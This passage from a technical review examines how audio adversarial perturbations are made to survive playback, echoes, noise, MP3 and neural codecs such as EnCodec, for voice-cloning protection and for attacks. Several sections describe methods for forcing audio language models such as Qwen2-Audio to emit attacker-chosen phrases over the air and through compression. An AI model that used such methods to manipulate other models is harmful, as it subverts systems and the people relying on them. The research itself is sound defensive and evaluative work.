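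The third augmentation multiplies the sound by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which changes its level by between about −1.9 and +1.6 dB. It comes after the noise is added, so it scales speech, perturbation and noise together and does not change the SNR. Level changes in ordinary use are larger. In open air, for example, doubling the distance from a loudspeaker lowers the level by about 6 dB.

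The augmentations don't include compression, although a speaker who posts a recording online can expect it. They also omit room echo, filtering and resampling. Resampling to 8 kHz, as for an ordinary telephone call, removes the upper half of the frequency range that FreeTalk perturbs.

### FreeTalk's results

Pu and colleagues protected recordings from VoxCeleb1, which contains interviews from YouTube, and LibriSpeech, which contains speech read aloud. They cloned the voices with five models and tested the clones with four verification models other than X-Vector. On VoxCeleb1, the lowest mismatch rate for any combination of cloning and verification model was 0.96. On LibriSpeech, the rates ranged from 0.67 to 0.95. The protected recordings had an MOS of 3.15 to 3.23, and the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed them exactly as it did the originals.

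The rate depended more on the verification model than on the cloning model. For LibriSpeech clones made with the cloning model Tacotron2-DCA, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 across the four verifiers. With ECAPA, the strictest verifier, it stayed between 0.67 and 0.73 across all five cloning models. The rate also depended on the surrogate. When Pu and colleagues used the verification model ERes2Net as the surrogate instead of X-Vector, the lowest rate on VoxCeleb1 fell from 0.96 to 0.72.

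They suggest that VoxCeleb1 gives better results because its speech is more natural and varied. Another possible reason is that interviews often contain background noise, and a cloning model may copy a noisy voice badly even without protection. The main results don't include mismatch rates for clones of the untouched recordings, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.96 comes from the perturbation.

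More importantly for robustness, Pu and colleagues gave the cloning models the protected recordings unaltered, and they do not report a test with noise, a time shift or compression applied before cloning. Their results are good evidence that the perturbation also works on unknown models, but they don't show whether it survives the transformations it was optimised for.

Augmentation can still help with unknown models, and FreeTalk's mismatch rates were higher with it. One might expect this because, as Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) explain in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, a model that receives randomly transformed inputs behaves like a large collection of slightly different models. A perturbation that works for most of them depends less on the details of any one.

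### Transformations outside the chosen distribution

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that EOT offers no guarantee for transformations the designer left out. Their printed objects worked in real photographs even though the simulated lighting and camera were crude, so an approximate distribution can be good enough. Some robustness also carries over between different kinds of transformation. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), image perturbations optimised only against Gaussian noise survived other image transformations better than ordinary perturbations did. A plausible explanation is that they push the image further past the decision boundary, which helps against many kinds of change.

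Audio experiments are less encouraging. Roh and colleagues optimised waveform perturbations through Opus, but these mostly failed after MP3 and always failed after AAC, although all three are lossy codecs.

A distribution can also be too small because the designer draws transformations from a fixed list. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, optimised perturbations under simulated room echoes and tested them under newly simulated ones. When the optimisation generated new echoes at every step, the recogniser produced the intended transcript in 86% of the trials. This fell to 46% to 48% with a fixed pool of 128 echoes, and to 14% to 18% with a pool of 32. The perturbations had overfitted to the pool, much as an ordinary perturbation overfits to one frame alignment. However, even the newly generated echoes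 were simulated, and none of these perturbations produced the exact transcript in a real office.

Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, a perturbation that survives rotation, movement and scaling together must be larger than one that only has to survive rotation. If the distribution is too wide, the task becomes impossible. Their example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which erases any perturbation.

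Perturbations can also be robust without EOT. Xu computed protective perturbations without using random transformations, and they withstood four kinds of processing. Their placement within the sound probably gave them some of the robustness that averaging provides in EOT.

### Conflicting gradients

Different transformations can push the perturbation in opposite directions. In the two-frequency example, the gradient at 4 kHz is 2, 0, −2 or 0, depending on the delay. These values average to zero, but an optimiser that draws one delay per step uses only one of them at a time, so it keeps moving the 4 kHz component up and down. The gradient at 4 kHz has a standard deviation of 1.41, while the gradient at 250 Hz stays close to 1. Averaging eight draws per step reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and averaging 40 reduces it to 0.22.

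Sitawarin and colleagues cite a general result on how much this slows the search. If the gradient estimates have standard deviation σ, then after N steps the remaining error is of the order of

1/N + σ/√N

The result is only a guide, because it assumes a smooth, convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have. Averaging k draws per step divides σ by √k and turns the second term into σ/√(kN). That term depends only on kN, the total number of model runs, so for a fixed amount of computing, extra steps help about as much as extra draws. This is a point in favour of FreeTalk's single draw per step, although its total of 100 model runs is small.

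Experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that many EOT searches stop well short of the best perturbation. They attacked an image classifier that randomly transforms every input as a defence and classifies 89% of unperturbed images correctly. Standard EOT lowered its accuracy only to 71%, while an improved search with the same transformations and perturbation size limit lowered it to 6%. The improved search changed the loss function, the way gradients pass through the network, and the optimiser, which averaged gradients from many earlier steps. The methods whose gradients varied least between draws of the transformations produced the strongest perturbations. Even the improved search needed more than 1,000 steps to level off, whereas about ten are enough for a classifier without random transformations.

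A failed EOT search therefore doesn't prove that no robust perturbation exists. But robust perturbations are harder to find for speech too. Using ordinary optimisation, Ettenhofer and colleagues found a working perturbation for 94.5% of the combinations of recording and target phrase. When the perturbation also had to withstand noise, echo and a random starting point, the rate fell to 71.5%, and to about half for the hardest phrases. The average SNR fell from 22.7 to 15.6 dB, so the robust perturbations were about 7 dB louder. Robustness also required a louder perturbation in the two-frequency example, though the matching 7 dB increase is a coincidence.

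### Computing time

The amount of computation grows with the number of optimisation steps times the number of random transformations drawn per step. Without any random transformations, Carlini and Wagner took about an hour to compute one perturbation on a 2017 graphics card, or a few minutes each when they computed ten at once. Drawing eight transformations per step would require eight times as much computation.

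Current voice-protection methods need much less computing time to begin with. Xu's method takes 80 steps and an average of 2.2 seconds per recording on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or about 27 milliseconds per step. In the same tests, two earlier methods, AntiFake at its official setting and VoiceGuard, took between 31 and 156 seconds. With 40 draws per step, computed one after another, Xu's method would take about 88 seconds, which is within that range. A thorough version of EOT is therefore practical for someone who protects a few clips before publishing them, but too slow for protecting speech as it is spoken.

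Some of this computation can be avoided. Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 rendered views but, because rendering was slow, reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next. *Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) describes sampling many transformed images as feasible but inefficient, and instead estimates their gradients from the gradient of the original image. For a linear score and a time shift, the corresponding shortcut is exact, because the moving average of a single gradient gives the same result as all the separate runs.

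FreeTalk's universal version saves time by reusing one pattern. The optimisation averages the loss over a set of one person's recordings and over random choices of which stretches to perturb. The printed algorithm for this version leaves out the three augmentations. With a pattern about one second long, the mismatch rates on recordings not used in the optimisation were between 0.72 and 1.00, and didn't rise steadily with the noise level. Measured with ECAPA, the rates at five increasing levels were 0.86, 0.72, 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00, so the result of a single optimisation run probably depends a good deal on chance.

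## Reverberation and playback through loudspeakers and microphones

Over-the-air playback, in which a loudspeaker plays a perturbed recording and a microphone picks it up, changes the recording in several ways at once. The loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, the room adds echoes, other sounds mix in, and the new recording starts at an unpredictable moment. Attackers face these changes whenever their target listens through a microphone. The same changes affect voice protection when someone plays protective noise during a live conversation, or when a cloner plays a published recording aloud and records it again.

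### What the devices and the room change

Manufacturers design most loudspeakers and microphones for the range of human hearing, 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but they don't handle all of it equally well. When Li and colleagues played a tone that swept through this range on a desktop loudspeaker, the recording was clearly weaker below about 50 Hz. The small speakers in laptops and phones usually lose much more of the bass. A perturbation that relies on frequencies the devices handle poorly loses that part of its effect.

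The echoes depend on the room and on where the loudspeaker and the microphone stand. The room impulse response describes them completely. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single very short click. A recording is in effect a series of such clicks, one per sample, and each sets off its own copy of the echo pattern, scaled by the height of the sample. Convolution adds up the overlapping copies:

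y[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n − 1] + h[2]·x[n − 2] + …

Here x is the original sound, h is the impulse response and y is the sound at the microphone. Suppose x is 4, 2, −3, 1 and the room has a single echo that arrives two samples late at half strength, so h is 1, 0, 0.5.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 4 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
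| Sound at the microphone | 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The echo cancels two thirds of the third sample and doubles the fourth, and the sound now lasts two samples longer. A real room's impulse response has thousands of values instead of three.

An echo also changes the balance between frequencies. If its path is one metre longer than the direct path, then at 3,400 Hz, where the wavelength is 10 cm, the echo arrives 10 wavelengths late and in step with the direct sound. An echo with half the amplitude of the direct sound then raises the total amplitude by 50%. If the microphone moves so that the path difference becomes 1.05 metres, the echo is half a wavelength out of step and halves the amplitude. The extra five centimetres lower the level at 3,400 Hz by 9.5 dB and change the levels at other frequencies by different amounts.

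If the speech and the perturbation come from the same loudspeaker, then within each frequency band the room multiplies both by the same factor, so their relative strength and phase hardly change. But the room also changes the balance between bands, and the perturbation was optimised for the original balance.

Late echoes also arrive in later frames. The reverberation time is how long echoes take to fade by 60 dB. If it is half a second and the decay is smooth, more than half of the echoes' energy arrives over 20 milliseconds after the first echo, when DeepSpeech has already started a new frame. A perturbation played from a separate loudspeaker also has a different impulse response from the speech, which changes their relative phase in every band.

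### Echoes in the optimisation, 2018 and 2019

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for DeepSpeech failed when played aloud. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked the same recogniser with a version of EOT that covers playback. They passed the perturbation through a band-pass filter, which keeps only a middle range of frequencies. They then convolved the perturbed sound with impulse responses from a collection of 615, recorded by other researchers in real rooms, and added white noise. Apart from a penalty on loudness, the task was:

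minimise 𝔼[L(f((x + B(δ)) ∗ h + w))] over δ

B is the filter, h an impulse response, w the noise and ∗ convolution, and the average runs over h and w.

Yakura and Sakuma tested the result in a real meeting room, with a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and also by broadcasting it to a portable FM radio. The carriers were two four-second clips of music, and the target phrases had two or three words. For all six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a perturbation that worked in all ten plays in each setting. These perturbations were loud, with SNRs from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has almost the same power as the music.

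The perfect scores partly reflect selection. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions from the optimisation ten times each and reported the quietest one that never failed. A version with a true success rate of 80% has about a 1% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so with hundreds of versions, one may well do so by luck. Versions that worked at least half the time were 0.4 to 6.1 dB quieter.

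They also tested one phrase with some of the measures left out, to see which ones mattered. In this room, no single measure was enough. Of the three pairs, only the filter with the noise produced a working perturbation, and it was about 4 dB louder than the music. Adding the impulse responses raised the SNR to 9.3 dB on one clip and 11.8 dB on the other, so the perturbation needed only a fifth or a sixth of the amplitude.

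Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, moved from short phrases to full sentences and from recorded echoes to simulated ones. Their simulator treats each wall as a mirror, so each echo seems to come from an imaginary loudspeaker behind it. The simulation requires only the room's dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so it can generate any number of rooms. They used 1,000 simulated rooms for optimisation and another 100 from the same distribution for testing, and attacked Lingvo with 100 recordings of read speech.

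Ordinary perturbations never produced the target sentence in the simulated test rooms. Perturbations optimised over rooms succeeded 63% of the time, or 65% with a slightly higher limit on loudness. The success rate fell to 50% when a masking model made the perturbations less audible. Lingvo transcribed only 31% of the unperturbed sentences exactly in the same rooms, so the perturbations withstood simulated echo better than ordinary speech did. However, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations don't fully work over the air.

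Optimising over rooms also gave some resistance to time shifts. When Dörr and colleagues shifted four of the louder perturbations from this work, the transcripts stayed close to the target, although the versions with masking were more sensitive. The resistance probably arises because rooms with different distances between loudspeaker and microphone also introduce different delays, since sound takes about 47 samples to travel a metre.

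### Playback in real rooms, 2020 to 2023

Optimising perturbations with random time shifts alone did little to help them survive real playback. Dörr and colleagues placed a loudspeaker 10 cm from a microphone in a furnished home and recorded each of four perturbed files 20 times. The number of character edits needed to turn the transcript into the target was 49% to 86% of the target's length with shifts in the optimisation, and 61% to 97% without them. Shifts had almost no effect on the perturbations optimised with them when the files were fed directly into DeepSpeech, so most of the remaining failure must come from other effects of playback. Part of it came from DeepSpeech itself, which also made errors of 25% to 56% on ordinary speech recorded in the same way.

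Li and colleagues had much better results on an easier task, in which half-second perturbations only had to make a model choose a particular wrong answer from ten speakers or ten spoken commands. They optimised over random delays, 218 recorded impulse responses and 92 recordings of background noise, and used a band-pass filter that let through a much wider range of frequencies than Yakura and Sakuma's. None of the impulse responses came from the test rooms. In the indoor tests, one loudspeaker played recorded speech while another, 2.6 or 2.7 metres from the microphone, played the perturbation at uncontrolled times.

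| Place | Success against speaker recognition | Success against command recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Office, both loudspeakers on one side | 186 of 225 (83%) | 205 of 225 (91%) |
| Office, loudspeakers on different sides | 208 of 225 (92%) | 207 of 225 (92%) |
| Apartment | 209 of 225 (93%) | 195 of 225 (87%) |
| Car, engine off | 48 of 50 (96%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Car, engine idling | 48 of 50 (96%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
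| Car, driving | 37 of 50 (74%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

Each group of 225 plays covers only five pairs of true and target answers and 15 speech clips, so the evidence is more limited than it would appear from the number of plays. Still, the perturbations also worked against live speech. Four participants spoke commands while a laptop or a loudspeaker played the perturbation, and it failed in only three of 240 trials.

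Background noise affected the success rate once it was nearly as loud as the perturbation. In the moving car, the road noise was about 65 dB and the perturbation 55 to 60 dB. In a quiet room with background noise of 41 to 43 dB, the success rate was 100% with the perturbation at 55 dB, 94% at 50 dB and 64% at 45 dB.

Ettenhofer and colleagues found that their robust perturbations for whole sentences worked far less well in real playback than in simulation. They measured word error rate against the target sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. The average rate was 37% under simulated transformations, but in a small office it was 95% with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone, 98% at two metres and 99% at three.

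Ettenhofer and colleagues then tried simulated rooms more like the office, using only their shortest sentence. With reverberation times of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2 to 0.8, the word error rate at 50 cm fell from 95% to 75%, and 8.4% of the recordings produced the exact sentence. Two of the 50 carriers worked every time and account for about half of these successes. The team had not measured the office's reverberation time but chose the range by testing several ranges there, so some of the gain may be luck. They also cite another team's experiments, in which matching the reverberation time to the room made the results worse.

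The position of the devices may matter more than the room. In the simulations, a fixed pool of echoes from different positions in one room worked about as well as a pool from many rooms. This fits the calculation above, in which moving a microphone by a few centimetres changes the balance between frequencies. But the simulated echoes included different positions, so position doesn't explain the failure in the office. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out how the loudspeaker and microphone change the sound.

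### Random frequency masking

An experiment in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) supports that suspicion. It compared augmentations for attacks on Qwen2-Audio in real playback. The researchers optimised a sound to make the model produce a chosen phrase, played it on a Chromebook laptop and recorded it with an iPhone 15. The sound had no carrier, so it didn't have to compete with speech.

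The first augmentation shifts the sound by a random amount and moves the part that runs off one end to the other. The second adds random noise. The third, frequency masking, computes the STFT, sets randomly chosen frequency bands to zero, turns the result back into sound and restores the original peak level. (Masking here means blanking out, and has nothing to do with masking in human hearing.)

| Augmentations during optimisation | Success after playback |
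|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts | 0% |
| Shifts and noise | 0% |
| Shifts and frequency masking | 70% |
| Shifts, noise and frequency masking | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of ten sampled model responses that contained the phrase, so 70% means seven of ten. Responses to the same recording can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The ten responses did not come from ten playbacks, so the percentages don't show how much success would vary from one playback to the next. They also come from one loudspeaker and one phone.

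The increase from 0% to 70% is too large to be due to chance. The increase from 70% to 100% is less certain, because if both versions worked equally well, a split as uneven as seven successes versus ten would still occur about one time in five. Sadasivan and colleagues call frequency masking the key augmentation, but they didn't test it without shifts, so its effect may depend on them.

The only reason given for masking is that it prepares the sound for spectral changes in the recording. It may matter so much because it stops the perturbation from depending on a few bands. Suppose a perturbation needs a total effect of 1 to succeed and gets 0.6 from each of two bands. If the loudspeaker loses one of them, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the perturbation fails. If it instead gets 0.1 from each of 12 bands, losing one leaves 1.1 and it still works. Without masking, nothing in the optimisation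 favours the second design. With masking, the first design fails whenever a random mask covers either of its bands, which raises its average loss.

This is an interpretation, since none of these studies measured how the effect spreads over the bands. Masking may also help simply because it is a severe distortion, which forces the optimiser to leave a larger margin.

The earlier experiments are consistent with the devices' frequency response being a major obstacle. The table compares what each method took into account.

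| Study | Frequency range | Echoes | Noise | Shifts | Real playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | Band-pass filter | Recorded | Yes | No | All ten plays, for selected versions |
| Qin and colleagues | – | Simulated | No | No | Not fully working |
| Dörr and colleagues | – | No | No | Yes | Transcripts mostly far from the target |
| Li and colleagues | Band-pass filter | Recorded | Yes | Yes | 83% to 93% indoors |
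| Ettenhofer and colleagues | – | Simulated | Yes | Yes | 0%, or 8.4% with adjusted echoes |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Random masking | No | Yes | Yes | 100% of ten outputs |

All three methods that dealt with the frequency range worked in real playback, and the others mostly failed. Band-pass filtering and random masking both make the perturbation less dependent on frequencies that a device may lose. The comparison is only weak evidence that dealing with the frequency range helps, because the successful studies also had easier tasks, with short phrases or ten possible answers.

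### Transformations that the optimisation left out

Sadasivan and colleagues also processed their most robust sound in ways the optimisation hadn't included, using both the original file and the phone recording. First, they changed the sample rate. The original file still worked every time at 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal rate, but failed at 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4 times. The phone recording failed at all five rates. The paper doesn't specify whether they converted the audio back to 16 kHz afterwards. If they didn't, the model received it at a different speed and pitch, which is a much harsher change than ordinary resampling.

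The second test used spectral noise reduction, which estimates the background noise in each frequency band and turns down whatever doesn't rise above it. At full strength, it reduced the original file's success rate from 100% to 70% and the re-recorded version's to 0%. At 75% strength or less, it had no effect on either. A neural codec, which the next section covers, was more damaging than noise reduction.

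In both tests, the original file survived processing that defeated the re-recorded version. Playback probably removed most of the perturbation's margin, even though the phrase still came out every time without further processing. A 100% success rate after playback is therefore a poor guide to whether the perturbation will survive one more transformation. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about these steps could include them in the optimisation, as the team had done with time shifts.

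### Protective noise in a real room

A protective perturbation has an easier goal than most of these attacks, because any wrong voice will do. Sadasivan and colleagues ran one test with a similarly loose goal, using computed noise only to disturb the transcription of speech playing at the same time. They measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of its words and rises as the words become less likely. For 25 recordings with four outputs each, perplexity averaged 1.0 with speech alone, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with the computed noise. The effect of the computed noise was uneven, with a standard deviation of 17.4.

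The live test of *SafeSpeech* took place in a very quiet room, with a background level of 22 dBA. Noise played at 40 dBA, 18 dB above the background, stopped two of three cloning models but not F5-TTS. Before protection begins, the system must record about five seconds of the speaker and then compute the noise, which took 10.6 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. It can then play the same pattern over whatever the person says next.

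A cloner could play a published recording aloud and record it again, and this risk remains even if the cloner can't record the speaker directly, as Xu assumes. Re-recording would damage the perturbation less than live playback in one respect, because the speech and the perturbation come from the same loudspeaker and stay aligned. But several of the perturbations that survived playback in the attack experiments were far louder than anyone would want in a published recording of their speech.

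In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiment, the augmentations most like FreeTalk's were shifts with noise, which had a success rate of 0%. The comparison is loose because FreeTalk doesn't need an exact phrase and keeps its perturbation in a middle range of frequencies, which most devices reproduce reasonably well.

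## Making a perturbation survive MP3 and neural codecs

Lossy compression needs special treatment in the optimisation, because gradients can't pass through its rounding.

### Why gradient descent fails at a rounding step

Suppose a codec rounds values to the nearest 0.1, so a carrier value of 0.52 becomes 0.5. Adding a perturbation of 0.02 gives 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. Adding 0.04 gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. A designer who needs an output of 0.6 can therefore get it with a perturbation of 0.04.

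Gradient descent can't find that solution. Raising the value slightly from 0.52 doesn't change the output, so the gradient there is zero. The same is true at every other value except the thresholds (0.45, 0.55 and so on), where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

The backward pass computes the gradient for δ by multiplying the slopes of all the steps between δ and the loss. If any slope is zero, the whole product is zero, however sensitive the model is to the codec's output. The optimiser then leaves δ at its starting value.

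### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator runs the real codec in the forward pass and treats it as the identity, with a slope of 1, in the backward pass. If Q is the codec, designers can write this as

C(x) = x + stop(Q(x) − x)

where "stop" marks a term that the backward pass treats as a constant. In the forward pass, the two copies of x cancel and C(x) equals Q(x). In the backward pass, only the first x counts.

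In the example, suppose the loss falls as the output rises and each step changes δ by 0.01. The model's gradient now reaches δ unchanged, so δ grows with each step. After two steps the output is still 0.5 and the loss hasn't improved, but after four steps δ is 0.04 and the output is 0.6.

The gradient was wrong at every step because it predicted a rise of 0.01 each time, while the output stayed the same and then jumped by 0.1. But the output rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 added to the input, so the average slope is 1. The errors also average out over many values. If 1,000 values are spread evenly between the thresholds and the perturbation adds 0.02 to each, a fifth of them cross a threshold and rise by 0.1, so the average rise is 0.02, as the estimator predicts.

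Adding random noise before the codec has the same effect on a single value. With noise spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, an input of 0.52 becomes 0.6 in 20% of draws and 0.5 in the rest, so the average output is 0.52. Likewise, an input of 0.54 gives an average output of 0.54. The straight-through slope is then exactly right for the average output, but it may not be right for the average loss because the model isn't linear.

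Carlini and Wagner applied the estimator to MP3 in 2018, an early use of it for audio. They computed gradients as if MP3 compression were the identity, and DeepSpeech transcribed the compressed recordings as the chosen phrases. They explain that individual gradient steps are probably wrong but become useful in aggregate. The perturbations had to be louder, and they report neither a bitrate nor a success rate for this test.

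### When the wrong gradient misleads

The average slope is close to 1 only if the perturbation can push values across rounding thresholds. Suppose the codec rounds a quiet frequency band to whole numbers and the carrier's value there is 0.05. The output stays at zero until the perturbation adds 0.45. If the perturbation is limited to 0.1, no permitted change survives, yet the estimator still gives a slope of 1. The optimiser then adds sound that the codec will remove. The same happens at high frequencies that a low-bitrate codec cuts off.

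Delay in the codec's output causes a different error, because the estimator assigns each gradient to the wrong input samples. This weakens or reverses the gradient at high frequencies, just as a relative shift weakens or reverses a perturbation's effect. Trimming a constant delay before computing the loss corrects this error, but not other changes to the waveform.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimator on seven forms of compression in speaker-recognition experiments. It worked well for variable-bitrate MP3 and AAC. For the attack with the smallest margin, including the codec in the optimisation lowered the recogniser's accuracy from 87.4% to about 28% with MP3, and from 89.7% to about 20% with AAC. The perturbations became at most 4.1 dB louder.

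Under a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, including the codec in the attack did not lower accuracy below what ordinary perturbations had achieved. This was true for constant-bitrate MP3, AAC and three codecs used in calls (Opus, Speex and AMR). There was little room for improvement on MP3, because the strongest ordinary perturbations already worked despite the compression. An attack without a fixed limit could succeed more often, but its perturbations were about 18 dB louder for MP3 and 20 dB louder for AAC.

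Chen and colleagues measured how far each codec moved the waveform from the original. The variable-bitrate codecs moved it much less than the constant-bitrate ones, so the identity function approximated them better. This difference may be due to the very low constant bitrates (24 kbps for MP3, 15 for AAC and 8 for Opus) rather than to whether the bitrate varies, since the variable settings hardly affected the recognition of ordinary speech. Constant-bitrate MP3 at 128 kbps might be as easy to include as variable-bitrate MP3.

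### Differentiable stand-ins for a codec

Instead of pretending that the codec is the identity, a designer can replace it during optimisation with a smooth imitation. Much of an MP3 encoder needs no replacement, because its filters already have gradients. The rounding can become a softened staircase, such as

r(x) = x − 0.9 · (0.1/2π) · sin(2πx/0.1)

This function is nearly flat around the multiples of 0.1 and steep around the thresholds between them.

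| Input | Real output | Real gradient | Straight-through gradient | Smooth output | Smooth gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.72 |
| 0.54 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.532 | 1.73 |
| 0.56 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.568 | 1.73 |

Unlike the straight-through estimator, the smooth version gives a larger gradient near a threshold, where a small change is most likely to alter the real output. But the smooth output can also change when the real one does not. For example, moving from 0.52 to 0.54 raises the smooth output but leaves the real one unchanged. A perturbation can therefore overfit to the smooth version, so only a test with the real codec can show whether it survives.

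Another option is to train a neural network to reproduce a codec's output and take gradients through the network. This can account for the codec's delay and bit allocation as well as its rounding, to the extent that the network has learned them. Chen and colleagues suggest using more accurate approximations, or aligning the compressed sound with the original before computing gradients, but leave both to future work.

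A designer can also avoid computing the codec's gradient by making many small random changes, running each through the real codec and model, and estimating the overall gradient from the losses. In the same experiments, an attack that did this lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 23.1% with constant-bitrate AAC, and from 71.1% to 54.2% with MP3. It did worse when the bitrate varied, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less informative gradient estimates.

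### How a neural codec works

Engineers designed MP3's filters and hearing model by hand, whereas a neural codec learns from recordings how to compress sound. Its encoder, a neural network, turns each short frame of sound into a vector. The quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors, so the file stores only the entry's position in the list. The decoder, a second neural network, turns the entries at the stored positions back into sound.

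Suppose a codebook has four entries: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) for a frame of ordinary speech, and the nearest entry is (1, 0). A perturbation changes the vector to (0.8, 0.4), but the nearest entry is still (1, 0). The decoder receives the same input in both cases, so no trace of the perturbation remains in that frame.

MP3 rounds many values in each frame separately, and a perturbation usually pushes some of them across a rounding threshold, so part of it tends to survive. A neural codec with a single codebook represents the whole frame with one entry, so the frame either keeps its entry or switches to another. The entries are also learned from ordinary sound, so the codebook may have none close to a perturbation's unusual pattern.

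Real codecs use several codebooks in turn. In EnCodec, a neural codec from Meta, the second codebook approximates the error left by the first, the third approximates the error that remains after the second, and so on. EnCodec produces 75 vectors per second. Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so selecting one takes 10 bits, and each codebook uses 75 × 10 = 750 bits per second. A bitrate of 1.5 kbps therefore allows two codebooks, and 24 kbps allows 32. If a perturbation changes the vector only slightly, most of that change may be encoded in the later codebooks, which the lower bitrates leave out.

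None of this guarantees that the codec will remove the perturbation. The encoder is a neural network, so a perturbation could be optimised to change its output much more than an ordinary sound of the same loudness would. Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no usable gradient, but EnCodec was trained with a straight-through estimator to get around this, and an attacker can use the same method.

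### Testing a perturbation against EnCodec

Sadasivan and colleagues also passed their most robust sound, as the original file and as the phone recording, through EnCodec at five bitrates.

| EnCodec bitrate | Success, original file | Success, re-recorded sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| 3 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| 6 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

They call EnCodec the most effective of the defences they tried. This is striking because the sound had no carrier, so the codec could use all its bits on the perturbation, yet it still lost the detail that the model responded to. However, the figures come from one optimised sound. If each rate again counts ten sampled responses, 50% means five responses, which is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 81%. The test also doesn't show how much the defence impairs the model's understanding of ordinary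 speech at these bitrates.

The optimisation hadn't included EnCodec, so the test shows only that robustness to shifts, noise and missing frequency bands didn't carry over to a neural codec. A perturbation optimised with the codec might still survive it.

### Perturbations that fit what a codec keeps

Roh and colleagues used EnCodec to make perturbations. They changed its encoder's output vectors, skipped the codebooks, and decoded the result into sound. During optimisation, they also ran the sound through Opus with a straight-through estimator. On Qwen2-Audio, these perturbations succeeded in 80% to 88% of trials after Opus at 64 kbps or more, and in 74% to 90% after MP3, which the optimisation had not included. Waveform perturbations with the same SNR and the same Opus training never succeeded in more than 26% of trials.

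Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency, because codecs preserve low frequencies better. When EnCodec's vectors change, even randomly, its decoder produces little energy above 4 kHz. The perturbations made with EnCodec had 88% of their energy below 4 kHz, compared with 70% for the waveform perturbations.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. If a codec removed everything above 4 kHz, the waveform perturbation would lose about 1.5 dB and the EnCodec one about 0.5 dB, which is a small difference for such a large gap in success. The gap was also just as wide at 192 kbps, where Opus has enough bits to keep high frequencies. Changing EnCodec's vectors may just make a working perturbation easier to find.

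A separate comparison gives clearer evidence that including the codec in the optimisation helps. On music recordings, up to 60% of perturbations optimised with Opus included succeeded after Opus compression at 32 kbps or less, while none did when made the same way without it. Some of the benefit carried over to AAC at 64 kbps, where the success rate rose from 15% to 47.5%.

Low bitrates remained difficult even when the codec was included in the optimization. On speech recordings with another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, the attack succeeded 82% of the time without compression, 76% after Opus at 64 kbps, 62% at 32 kbps and 36% at 16 kbps. At lower bitrates, the codec removes more of the perturbation and the straight-through gradient is less accurate, and both probably contribute to the fall.

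AAC gave the least predictable results. On speech, the success rate after AAC was 54% to 66% with Qwen2.5-Omni but at most 2% with the other two models. A codec's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another. Roh and colleagues suggest that AAC's psychoacoustic model acts strongly on the range from 1 to 2.5 kHz, where EnCodec's decoder has its greatest effect. The results for Opus, MP3 and AAC also don't show whether these perturbations would survive EnCodec's own codebooks.

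### Protected speech after compression

A speaker who publishes a protected recording often can't choose the codec. Roh and colleagues note that messaging apps re-encode voice notes with Opus, and that streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. A protective perturbation should therefore withstand several codecs, but neither FreeTalk nor Xu's method includes any codec in its optimisation.

*SceneGuard* doesn't either, but it does test protected speech after MP3 compression at 128 and 64 kbps. The method mixes in background noise that suits the recording, such as street noise for speech recorded outdoors, and optimises the noise's overall level and how that level varies over time. The noise is 10 to 20 dB below the speech, so listeners can hear it. *SceneGuard* reports that the protection survived MP3, as one would expect of audible noise.

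Even before compression, the noise lowered the similarity between speaker embeddings by only 5.5%. That difference is statistically very clear, but it may be too small to stop a cloning model. The study used embeddings as a proxy for cloning and did not fully train a speech generator on the protected recordings. Its MP3 result therefore shows that a slight change in the embedding can survive compression, but not that the change would make a cloning model fail.

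A cloner who compresses a recording to weaken its protection probably loses little of the voice's likeness. For 22 cloning models, *RVCBench* reports similarity scores of 0.88 to 0.95 with fairly heavy compression (AAC at 32 kbps).

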